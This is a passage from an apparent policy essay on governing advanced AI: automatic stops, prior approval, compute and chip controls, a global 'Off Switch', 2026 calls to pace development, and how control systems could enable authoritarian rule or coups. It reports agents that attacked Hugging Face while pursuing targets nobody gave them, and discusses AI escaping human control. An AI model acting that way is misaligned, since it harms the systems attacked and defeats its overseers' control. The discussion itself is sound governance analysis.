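If people can't react in time, a regulator can automate the response or require developers to get approval before they act. Both are reasonable responses to delay, and they change who is accountable for a decision.

#### Automatic stops

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices pass a preset limit. A similar rule could cut off an AI agent as soon as a monitor detected the agent trying to enter a system without permission. The stop would take seconds, and an executive could not delay it to protect a product launch.

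False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, of which one is dangerous. Its monitor catches 99% of dangerous tasks and wrongly stops 0.1% of safe ones. It will stop about one dangerous task and ten safe ones a day, so roughly ten in every eleven stops will be mistakes. A mistaken stop hardly matters if the agent is drafting emails. If the agent runs software for an ambulance service, the company will want a person to check before anything stops, which brings back the delay of human review.

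An automatic stop can make it harder to tell who is responsible. The engineer who set the threshold may have left, the executive can blame the monitor, and the customer whose ambulance system stopped has nobody to argue with at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". Here, it moves to the people who define, measure and verify the trigger.

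A published threshold can also improve accountability, because legislators and critics can argue over it before anyone has an interest in a particular case, and an official can't quietly spare a favoured company. This requires that the public can see the threshold and any change to it, and that a named person is responsible for both. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want emergency stops to be short, with a quick appeal and an extension only from an independent body. People could then still challenge a stop after it happens, but how to divide the power to impose one remains unresolved.

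#### Prior approval

When a regulator must approve a training run before it starts, a slow decision burdens the developer instead of leaving the public exposed to the run. Prior approval makes most sense for irreversible harms. It also requires a named official to approve the run, so anyone investigating an accident later can ask what that official knew.

But the official may be able to block a model without explaining the refusal, or even formally refusing. An agency that takes nine months to answer has blocked the model for that time without issuing a decision that a court could easily review. Approving a dangerous model may end the official's career, whereas holding back a useful one causes no accident and leaves few identifiable victims. Officials therefore have reason to be slow, and developers with good political connections have reason to seek private exceptions. Deadlines, written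 explanations and a right to challenge inaction in court would reduce the problem.

Approval may also reassure people more than it should. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people. An AI agency with too few experts might similarly approve whatever the developer had written. If something then went wrong, each could blame the other, with the developer citing the approval and the agency citing the developer's tests.

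Officials also can't approve models they don't know about. They could license a model's release while its developer was already running it internally, where the incidents of 2026 took place. To prevent that, they would have to require approval before training or internal use, and so inspect research much earlier and more closely. A developer might then move the work to a country without that requirement, which is one reason some people want international limits on compute.

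## Does safety require one central controller?

If a developer can escape a strict regulator by moving abroad, every country's safety depends on the laxest regulator. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe therefore conclude that somebody must be able to stop dangerous work anywhere in the world.

### The weakest developer

Suppose 20 developers can each build a model capable of causing a global catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of causing one in any given year. The chance that all 20 avoid it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the yearly risk is about 18%. Over ten years, the risk reaches 87%. With a single developer and the same 1% chance, the ten-year risk would be just under 10%.

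The riskiest developer can account for most of the total risk. Suppose 19 developers each cut their yearly risk to 0.1%, while the twentieth, in a hurry, runs a risk of 10%. The combined risk is 11.7%, and it would still be 10% if the 19 careful developers closed down. Voluntary standards do little to reduce this risk, because the developers who sign up are usually the careful ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei now argues for binding rules because one company that didn't comply could endanger the public.

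The calculation has some doubtful assumptions. It treats the developers as independent, although they hire from the same small pool of researchers and copy one another's methods. If they all shared one fatal flaw that made them fail together or not at all, 20 developers would be no more dangerous than one. The calculation also assumes that nobody can contain a failure once it starts. A developer's risk probably also depends on how many rivals it has, since competition may tempt it to skip tests and a monopoly may make it complacent.

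### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the physicists it dismissed would guess the reason. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom attributes this to luck.

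Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

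Changing people's motives wouldn't help much. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk from a weapon that is easy to make by only 5 or 10%, because in many scenarios a handful of them would be enough. He concludes that the only two remedies general enough are extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them.

Bostrom illustrates what the policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that watching the entire world, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of world output.

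Bostrom doesn't recommend building the surveillance system. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't say whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh the dangers, but he argues that waiting for proof could be fatal, since the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. A government could build it early and leave it on standby, though Bostrom admits that even this would make oppression more likely.

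The argument supports less surveillance than people often assume, because it calls only for the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. Constant monitoring also mainly addresses individuals who can do enormous harm alone. When the danger comes from states with strong reasons to strike first or race ahead, Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance could make matters worse and the remedy is an enforceable agreement. He lists AI among the technologies that might create that kind of danger. But the argument does not require legitimacy, and Bostrom notes that one superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would be enough as far as the hypothesis is concerned.

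### Why compute is the favoured point of control

Restricting materials can work against a weapon that needs uranium but not against one that needs only glass, and frontier AI is currently closer to the first case. Anyone can copy a research paper or a set of model weights, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which occupy large data centres and draw tens of megawatts. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A controller could therefore monitor a few factories and several hundred data centres without monitoring the public.

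#### Reporting thresholds

A reporting threshold requires developers to tell the government about any training run above a set amount of compute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Companies above it had to report their plans, explain how they would reduce the hazards, and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025.

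A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take almost 8,000 years to reach that threshold, while a cluster of 32,000 would take three months. The threshold therefore applied only to the largest projects, which limited the paperwork.

But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as researchers find ways to train with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then after five years 1,000 chips could do what once took 32,000, and after ten years about 30 could. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold and would eventually be asking universities and small firms for reports.

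#### Tracking chips

A registry would record each chip's serial number, its owner and every sale. Inspectors wouldn't need to look at every chip. Suppose the registry lists 10,000 chips at a data centre, but the owner has secretly sold 200 of them. If inspectors ask to see 150 of the listed chips (1.5%), chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one missing.

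#### Location checks

A chip could also help prove its location. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Connection delays can only make the chip look further away than it is.

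The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. Even when it works, it reveals only where the chip is. To find out what the chip is doing, a controller would need logs of the work or controls built into the hardware, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests developing to verify international agreements. In the strictest version, each chip would stop unless it received a new licence every few weeks. This would enforce a limit very effectively, but whoever issued the licences could disable the chips that any hospital, newspaper or rival company relied on.

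### An off-switch for the whole industry

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose using controls like these to stop frontier development everywhere. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and expect that machines much more capable than people would by default escape human control and probably cause extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide, and then use it for a "Halt", which might last for decades while researchers learned how to proceed safely.

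They compare this plan with three others. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and establish control over everyone else's. In a Light-Touch world, private companies carry on much as they do now. Under a Threat of Sabotage, rival powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck one another's projects. They rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in |
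|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The last column covers the risk of a stable global dictatorship, which papers in favour of a worldwide halt don't usually count among the catastrophes to avoid. Barnett and Scher rate their own plan no better on this risk than the present arrangement. They accept that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, but argue that careful design and enforcement by several countries can reduce the danger.

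These ratings are judgements, not calculations, and they assume the Halt works. If one country secretly broke the Halt, it could end up far ahead of the others. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, including how to build the Off Switch and which chips governments would have to monitor once a Halt had begun.

The ability to stop every AI project in the world is a form of power, even while nobody uses it, and "humanity" would have to decide to use it through particular governments. The claim that it should be uncontroversial for humanity to have this ability is therefore too hasty. Bostrom's warning about surveillance on standby also applies here.

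The Threat of Sabotage would restrain AI without a central controller. Each power would act as both sensor and actuator for its rivals, watching their projects and disabling any that went too far. This works only if each power can detect and disrupt a rival's project before it produces a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher think the arrangement is unstable and could lead to war. They add that if the powers cooperated enough to make it reliable, it might come to resemble the Off Switch closely.

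### One project instead of many

Other proposals would centralise the development of advanced AI as well as the power to stop it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse studies how the government might do this and how to make it safer, without taking a position on whether it is wise. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce materials and services towards national defence. If the government used the Act to claim most of the suitable compute, it could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any company, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

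A single project could apply the same safeguards to all frontier work and wouldn't have to release a model early to beat a domestic competitor. It could also protect its models better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights. Theft matters to the weakest-developer argument because anyone who steals a model becomes another developer.

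But a national project centralises AI development in only one country. Suppose the United States and China each merged their developers into one project, and the race between them raised each project's yearly risk to 10%. The combined risk would be 19%, slightly more than that of 20 less hurried developers at 1% each. Barnett and Scher call an American project extremely dangerous for similar reasons. The project would have to stay ahead, avoid war, keep control of systems that improve themselves, and then turn its lead into lasting control over other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse wants any such plan to be non-violent and to preserve adversaries' sovereignty, but concedes that this may be impossible.

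A joint international project would end the race if every capable country took part. Barnett and Scher mention a collaboration like CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one possible way to resume work after a Halt, but leave the details for later. CERN is a reassuring model partly because a particle accelerator can't be used to govern people. The partners in an AI project would have to agree on who could use the result, and against whom, before they knew what it could do.

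### The calls to pace development

In 2026 some people inside the AI companies began asking for slower AI development. Employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei (2026) adopted the phrase as his goal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had pursued targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

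Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been of little use in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can teach them more, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to have evaluators embedded in them first. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. After that, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

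*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and everyone would lose its benefits. It outlines a law instead. As Diario TI describes the law, government agencies or licensed testers would examine each frontier model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, and regulators could extend that wait.

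Amodei would rather limit models by their capabilities than cap compute. The agency would block a model that crossed a capability threshold unless its safety had improved to match, but he proposes no figures for the thresholds. Capability is closer than compute to what people fear, and a capability threshold doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper. But inspectors can't test a model's abilities until it has been at least partly trained, while they can count chips before training starts.

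His law would leave much decentralised. It would apply only to frontier companies, American states could impose stricter rules, and injured people could still sue. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

Some critics think this is much too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI.

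*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. A uniform slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the pace, even if Amodei is sincere and right about the risk.

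The governments that would have to cooperate were unenthusiastic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) notes that Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that it couldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Later in September, the two countries did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but each remains a separate controller, free to ignore what the other reports.

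### The case for several centres

Bostrom himself gives one of the best arguments against a central controller. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because the regime could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way. People under a bad national government can at least compare it with governments in other countries.

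An honest controller can also make mistakes. Suppose one agency checks every training run and misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If three such agencies checked each run, any of them could stop it, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would all miss only 0.1% of the dangerous runs. But if each agency wrongly stopped 5% of safe runs, the three together would stop about 14%.

#### Ostrom and polycentric governance

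The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who managed a common resource without a central authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described fishers at Alanya in Turkey who used to fight over the best fishing spots. They listed the spots, drew lots for them each September, and moved to the next spot each day. Anyone who took another boat's spot would meet the fisher entitled to it, so the fishers monitored one another.

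Ostrom called governance "polycentric" when it had several independent centres of decision with overlapping responsibilities. In her studies of American police, small forces generally did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, but crime laboratories benefited from serving a wider area. An AI equivalent might be a shared international laboratory for testing models, with separate national agencies to supervise the developers.

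The fishers Elinor Ostrom studied could tolerate some cheating, however. Many of the communities in her research gave first offenders a light penalty and increased it for repeat offences, which works when a single offence does little damage. If one illegal training run could cause a catastrophe, a light penalty afterwards would be useless. The fishers also lived near one another and expected to go on doing so, unlike an AI company and the people its model might harm on another continent.

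Even so, Ostrom's work exposes a gap in the argument for centralisation. The weakest-developer calculation shows that somebody must be able to stop each developer, but it doesn't have to be the same body for all of them. Aviation already works roughly like this. National authorities certify airlines, and other countries can ban an airline from their airspace if they distrust its home regulator. Countries that make AI chips could likewise refuse to supply a state that wouldn't supervise its developers. Refusing supply would still fail against a state that already had enough chips and didn't care what other countries thought.

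#### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They think it would be hard to enforce as training became cheaper, would concentrate power in the companies allowed to develop it, and would leave society badly prepared when a model eventually leaked. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can absorb misuse and accidents.

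They would put those defences near the target of an attack, as their example of phishing shows. It is hard to tell from a request for a persuasive email whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so a control on the model would have to restrict all persuasive writing. An email filter can block the fraud without doing that, because it can check the sender's address and where the links lead. Similarly, a laboratory that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders whichever AI model the customer has used.

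Resilience is useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about how slowly AI will change the world. But it takes time to build, and Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can win in general because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem far easier to use than to guard against.

#### Toner's case for dynamism

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously but worries about some of the proposed solutions. Her *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI* (2025) draws on a distinction made by the writer Virginia Postrel. Dynamists expect a good future to come from many people experimenting and correcting their mistakes, while supporters of stasis want someone to keep change under control. Toner observes that many AI safety proposals lean towards stasis, and that letting a few people control very powerful AI could also be disastrous.

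Toner has also suggested that governments could use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to strengthen defences, instead of trying to keep the capability scarce permanently. After a leading developer first reaches such a capability, others usually can't afford to copy it for a while. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". If a new model could find flaws in hospital software, for example, hospitals might have a year or two to repair their systems before criminals had a similar model.

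Her argument is strongest where people can learn from failures. Experimenting is a poor way to find out which models could end civilisation, and a buffer doesn't help if the first developer to reach the capability loses control of it. But uncertainty also counts against a central project, because nobody yet knows which safety method will work, and a single project that chose the wrong one would have no rival to show it the mistake.

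### When the balance reverses

The opening calculation compared 20 developers with one and assumed that the one would always use its power well. Suppose instead that the central body has a yearly chance q of being captured by people who use it to dominate everyone else. Let w be the harm of that capture compared with the harm of an AI catastrophe, so that w is 1 if they are equally bad. If there are n developers, each with a yearly risk of p, a central body with the same risk is the better choice only when

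p + q × w < 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 developers at 1% each, the right-hand side is 18.2%, so the central body is better as long as q × w is below 17.2%. If capture is as bad as a catastrophe and has a 5% yearly chance, the total for the central body is 6%, well below 18.2%. If the yearly chance is 20%, the total rises to 21% and the central body is the worse option.

The weight w, which measures how bad capture is relative to the catastrophe, matters as much as the probability of capture. Someone who fears extinction may set w at a half because they think people can recover from tyranny. But if the catastrophe is a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a permanent dictatorship is far worse. With a w of 4, a 5% chance of capture reverses the answer.

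The result also changes with facts about AI:

| Situation | Yearly risk with separate developers | Yearly risk with a central body, ignoring capture | Central body loses if q × w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 developers at 1% each | 18.2% | 1% | 17.2% |
| Three developers at 1% each | 3.0% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 20 developers, and defences contain nine failures in ten | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 20 developers, but five others continue in secret at 3% each once a central body bans them | 18.2% | 15.0% | 3.2% |

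All these numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of q. The formula also omits the risk that one of the separate developers uses its own AI to seize power, which would count in favour of centralisation. It still helps locate the disagreement, because a modest change in any of three facts would let the risk of capture settle the question.

The evidence suggests that people disagree more about such facts than about what they value. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy agreed that extinction would be unacceptable but disagreed about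 how fast capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests on one podcast are a narrow sample. Forecasts also can't settle the moral question of how much weight to give the risk of tyranny.

#### How many actors can cause a catastrophe?

Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If only those two can build a catastrophic model, merging them would add little safety and create a monopoly. The number of groups with such a model could rise quickly if developers published the weights or thieves stole them. Barnett and Scher expect highly capable open models if the present course continues. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly but sees this as a protection, because no single actor could then keep a decisive advantage.

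#### Can defence keep up?

LeCun expects a personal AI assistant to block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but not from extinction. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and corrected more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which is encouraging because a company could repair so many, but less encouraging because a leading AI developer had them. Defence may well keep up in software, where a company can send a repair to a million computers overnight, but fall behind in biology, where nobody can update human bodies as easily.

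#### Will compute stay easy to track?

Compute controls work best if dangerous models continue to need huge clusters. If training gets much cheaper, or developers learn to spread it over many small sites, a controller will no longer be able to detect them. It could then give up or start to monitor laptops, internet traffic and researchers. This wider surveillance would bring it much closer to Bostrom's Panopticon and make capture of the controller more harmful, and secret developers could still evade it.

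This creates a problem for supporters of centralisation. In the arithmetic, a central body prevents the most harm when many actors could cause a catastrophe. But the chips would then probably be cheap and scattered, and finding them would take the most intrusive surveillance. Control would be much easier while only a few companies and large data centres matter, but a few governments that inspected one another could probably provide it without giving all the powers to one body.

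## How could a system for controlling AI serve authoritarian rule?

The choice between one controller and many depends partly on how likely a central controller is to fall into the wrong hands. Nobody can estimate this from direct experience, because no government has run a strong system for controlling AI for long. But governments have misused other kinds of regulators, databases and licences, and those cases help identify the conditions that make misuse possible.

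### Four routes from safety to repression

The imaginary incident regulator can suspend a model after more than ten serious incidents in a month. Suppose it also collects developers' logs and licenses their chips. A government that wanted to silence its opponents could then misuse the regulator in at least four ways.

#### Capturing the body that sets the goals

When the agency's board members finish their terms, the government replaces them with loyalists. The new board keeps the limit of ten but expands the definition of a serious incident to include answers that "undermine confidence in public institutions". Developers retrain their models to avoid such answers, because each one now counts towards a suspension. The inspectors carry on as before, and the feedback loop works just as well.

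This can happen when one party can choose the whole board and the board can change the reference value without anyone else's consent. Hungary's media regulator is a close parallel. In 2010 the governing party, Fidesz, set up a Media Council and filled all five seats with its own nominees for nine-year terms. The council later refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a radio station critical of the government, citing faults in the station's paperwork, and Klubrádió lost its frequency in 2021.

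After a capture like this, the public could no longer change the agency's goals, even if the agency had AI firmly under control.

#### Turning the sensors on people

The agency requires developers to verify their users' identities and record dangerous requests. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot and five of them are planning an attack. A monitor that catches all five and wrongly flags one user in a thousand will list about 10,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. The police ask to see the list during a murder investigation, then get permanent access. Eventually an official searches the logs for people who asked how to organise a strike.

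A system for controlling AI can serve authoritarian rule only if its records identify people and no enforceable law prevents those records from being used for other purposes. Both conditions existed in Moscow, where the metro introduced a system called Sfera so that passengers could pay by showing their faces. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters shortly before public holidays, when no protest had begun. A 2022 Russian law restricts the use of biometric data but exempts the police and intelligence services.

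#### Stopping rivals and critics

Suppose a developer's model becomes popular with journalists, who use it to search leaked documents about a minister. The minister can't openly ban the model for this, so an official orders a safety review and suspends the model until the review is finished. Customers move to a competitor with friends in government. After three months the developer agrees to remove the document search, and the review finds no further problems. An official who also controlled chip licences could do the same to a newspaper that ran its own model.

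To use a control system for authoritarian ends, an official needs the power to stop a model first and give reasons later, with no independent body able to reverse the order quickly. Mexico's government had similar power over newspapers from 1935, when it set up a company that came to monopolise the supply of newsprint. Officials could punish a critical newspaper by withholding newsprint or calling in its debts, without censoring an article.

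A US order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can get a model withdrawn. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The letter told the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so within hours it had begun switching off access for everyone.

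The government was worried about a possible way round the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Commerce Department lifted the controls by 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that customers regained access on 1 July.

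None of these accounts describes the order as punishment for criticism, so it shows how fast such a power works but is not evidence of abuse. An official who wanted to punish a company could still send a similar letter. Anthropic, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), says governments should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

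#### Treating dissent as a disturbance

Officials could come to see criticism as a disturbance to counteract, as a heating system counteracts cold weather. Suppose the agency sets a target for public trust in AI, and trust falls after a journalist reveals that inspectors have been reading private messages. The agency could stop reading the messages, or it could ask developers to make their chatbots play down the story. Either might bring trust back to the target. If people then look for ways round the chatbots' restrictions, the agency can treat their behaviour as proof that it needs stricter controls.

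A system for controlling AI could serve authoritarian rule when the people whom the agency classes as a disturbance have no way to argue that the goal is wrong. Basir's model of hospital triage has an early form of this problem, because it lists users' adaptation to the software alongside attacks on it.

Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included delusions about reforming society, and confined them in hospitals. If a patient insisted that he was sane and the government was wrong, the psychiatrists took this as confirmation of the diagnosis.

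### What did six real systems have in common?

Sania and colleagues did not study schemes for controlling AI. They asked which features of AI systems already in use help governments and others to act in authoritarian ways, in democracies as well as dictatorships. They selected systems that met four conditions. There had to be credible evidence that the system used AI, and it had to be a tool for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. The systems also had to come from different kinds of political regime and have enough public documentation in English. Six were chosen:

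| System | Where, and type of regime | Purpose | A problem that Sania and colleagues identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Reading number plates | Private owners face weaker oversight than police |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Finding suspects in the street | Officers have wide discretion over proportionate use |
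| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy; used in Gaza | Recommending people as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang in China, closed autocracy | Identifying security threats | It combines medical, location and many other records |
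| Sfera | Moscow, electoral autocracy | Taking metro payments | The law exempts police from limits on biometric data |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchase and testing to oversight and current use. Their sources included procurement notices, technical audits, testimony and leaked screenshots, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. They then looked for features that contributed to any of six characteristics of authoritarian government: a monopoly of force, weakened accountability, safeguards that exist only for show, control of information, repression before anyone has acted, and the exclusion of particular groups.

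Six factors recurred:

- People relied too heavily on automated decisions.
- Operators combined large amounts of data from different sources.
- Police or armed forces took over administrative systems, or connected AI to military ones.
- Laws and oversight had gaps.
- Users did not follow the rules meant to restrain them.
- The systems harmed protected groups, such as ethnic minorities.

The fifth factor seriously weakens human review as a safeguard against abuse. Police officers who search Flock's database must record their reason, but many enter reasons too vague for an auditor to use. Israel's military says analysts check whether Lavender's targets meet the requirements of international law, but investigative reporters found that analysts under pressure to meet performance standards checked only that the target was male.

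Sania and colleagues found similar factors in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the factors to differ greatly. They also found that repression doesn't require advanced AI. In Xinjiang, the authorities use sophisticated computer vision to collect data on Uyghurs, including algorithms designed to recognise them by ethnicity, but they use simple rules to decide whom to detain. Officials can record whether someone has donated to a mosque.

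The type of regime may still affect what happens next. Of the six systems, officials have formally dismantled only SlimmeCheck. Amsterdam tested it, found that it did worse than the existing method, and cited the results when closing it down. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, and the other four are expanding. One closure is weak evidence, but nothing comparable happened in Moscow or Xinjiang.

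The study has other limits, most of which Sania and colleagues acknowledge. The six systems differ too much in scale and purpose to support broad generalisations, and the researchers had little information about how most of them were designed or tested. They also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left protective ones for later work. Their findings therefore can't show how often a feature leads to repression, and a national health service, for example, may combine as much data as a police force without detaining anyone.

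#### Can scattered systems serve authoritarian ends?

Sania and colleagues found that spreading an AI system among many owners to guard against capture can create other problems. Their example is Flock, which has cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Businesses and homeowners' associations are among its customers and own the data their cameras collect, but receive no legal or ethical training. Informal sharing lets federal agencies obtain data that state law would otherwise keep from them. The company can't detect when a user abuses the system, and no single authority can shut the whole network down.

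Decentralisation alone is therefore no protection. Thousands of owners can each add a little to the surveillance of a city, with none of them responsible for the result. However, this finding rests on one case, and Flock is only partly decentralised. Its cameras have many owners, but one company supplies the network, and police have searched it nationwide. This may be the worst combination, because responsibility is spread across many owners while the data are easy to bring together. The Turkish fishers whom Elinor Ostrom studied had good reason to watch one another, but a homeowners' association has no reason to check how a distant police department uses the association's footage.

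### How does China's social credit system work?

According to research on how it works in practice, China's social credit system is less unified and less advanced than many people imagine. They picture a central computer that gives each citizen a score for good behaviour. Sania and colleagues mention the system only briefly, as an example of mass surveillance that gathers large amounts of data for "behavioral scoring".

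China has no national score for individuals. The government published a plan in 2014 that brought together measures against unpaid debts, fraud, unsafe food and companies that broke regulations. Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee found in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that its main targets were companies and that its parts were poorly connected. Some cities experimented with points for residents. Rongcheng, for example, started each person at 1,000 and added or deducted points for their conduct. Sesame Credit, which foreign journalists often confused with the government's system, was a private scheme run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

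The system still imposes harsh penalties, mainly through blacklists. China's courts list people who have failed to comply with a judgment, usually to pay a debt, and anyone on that list may be unable to buy a plane or high-speed train ticket. By the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million purchases of plane tickets. Liu Hu, a journalist who had investigated official corruption, discovered that he couldn't book a flight after he lost a defamation case and the court rejected his apology as insincere. The restriction relied on a court judgment and an identity check at the ticket office, without any score from an AI system.

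In a survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka (2019), about 80% of more than 2,000 Chinese internet users supported China's social credit system, although people in a one-party state may be careful about what they tell a researcher. Critics inside China objected that local schemes punished trivial behaviour, and in December 2020 the central government told officials that penalties must have a basis in law.

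Social credit is therefore poor evidence that an all-seeing AI already governs China. The IJOP is much closer to that picture, but it operates in one region and mainly against one population. Critics who cite social credit as proof of what AI control would bring often describe what they predict as if it already existed. Liu's case is better evidence for the narrower claim that an authoritarian state can use a penalty designed for debtors against one of its critics.

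### AI-enabled coups

A ruler who uses the systems described so far still needs people to run them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that more advanced AI could remove that need. Coups have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

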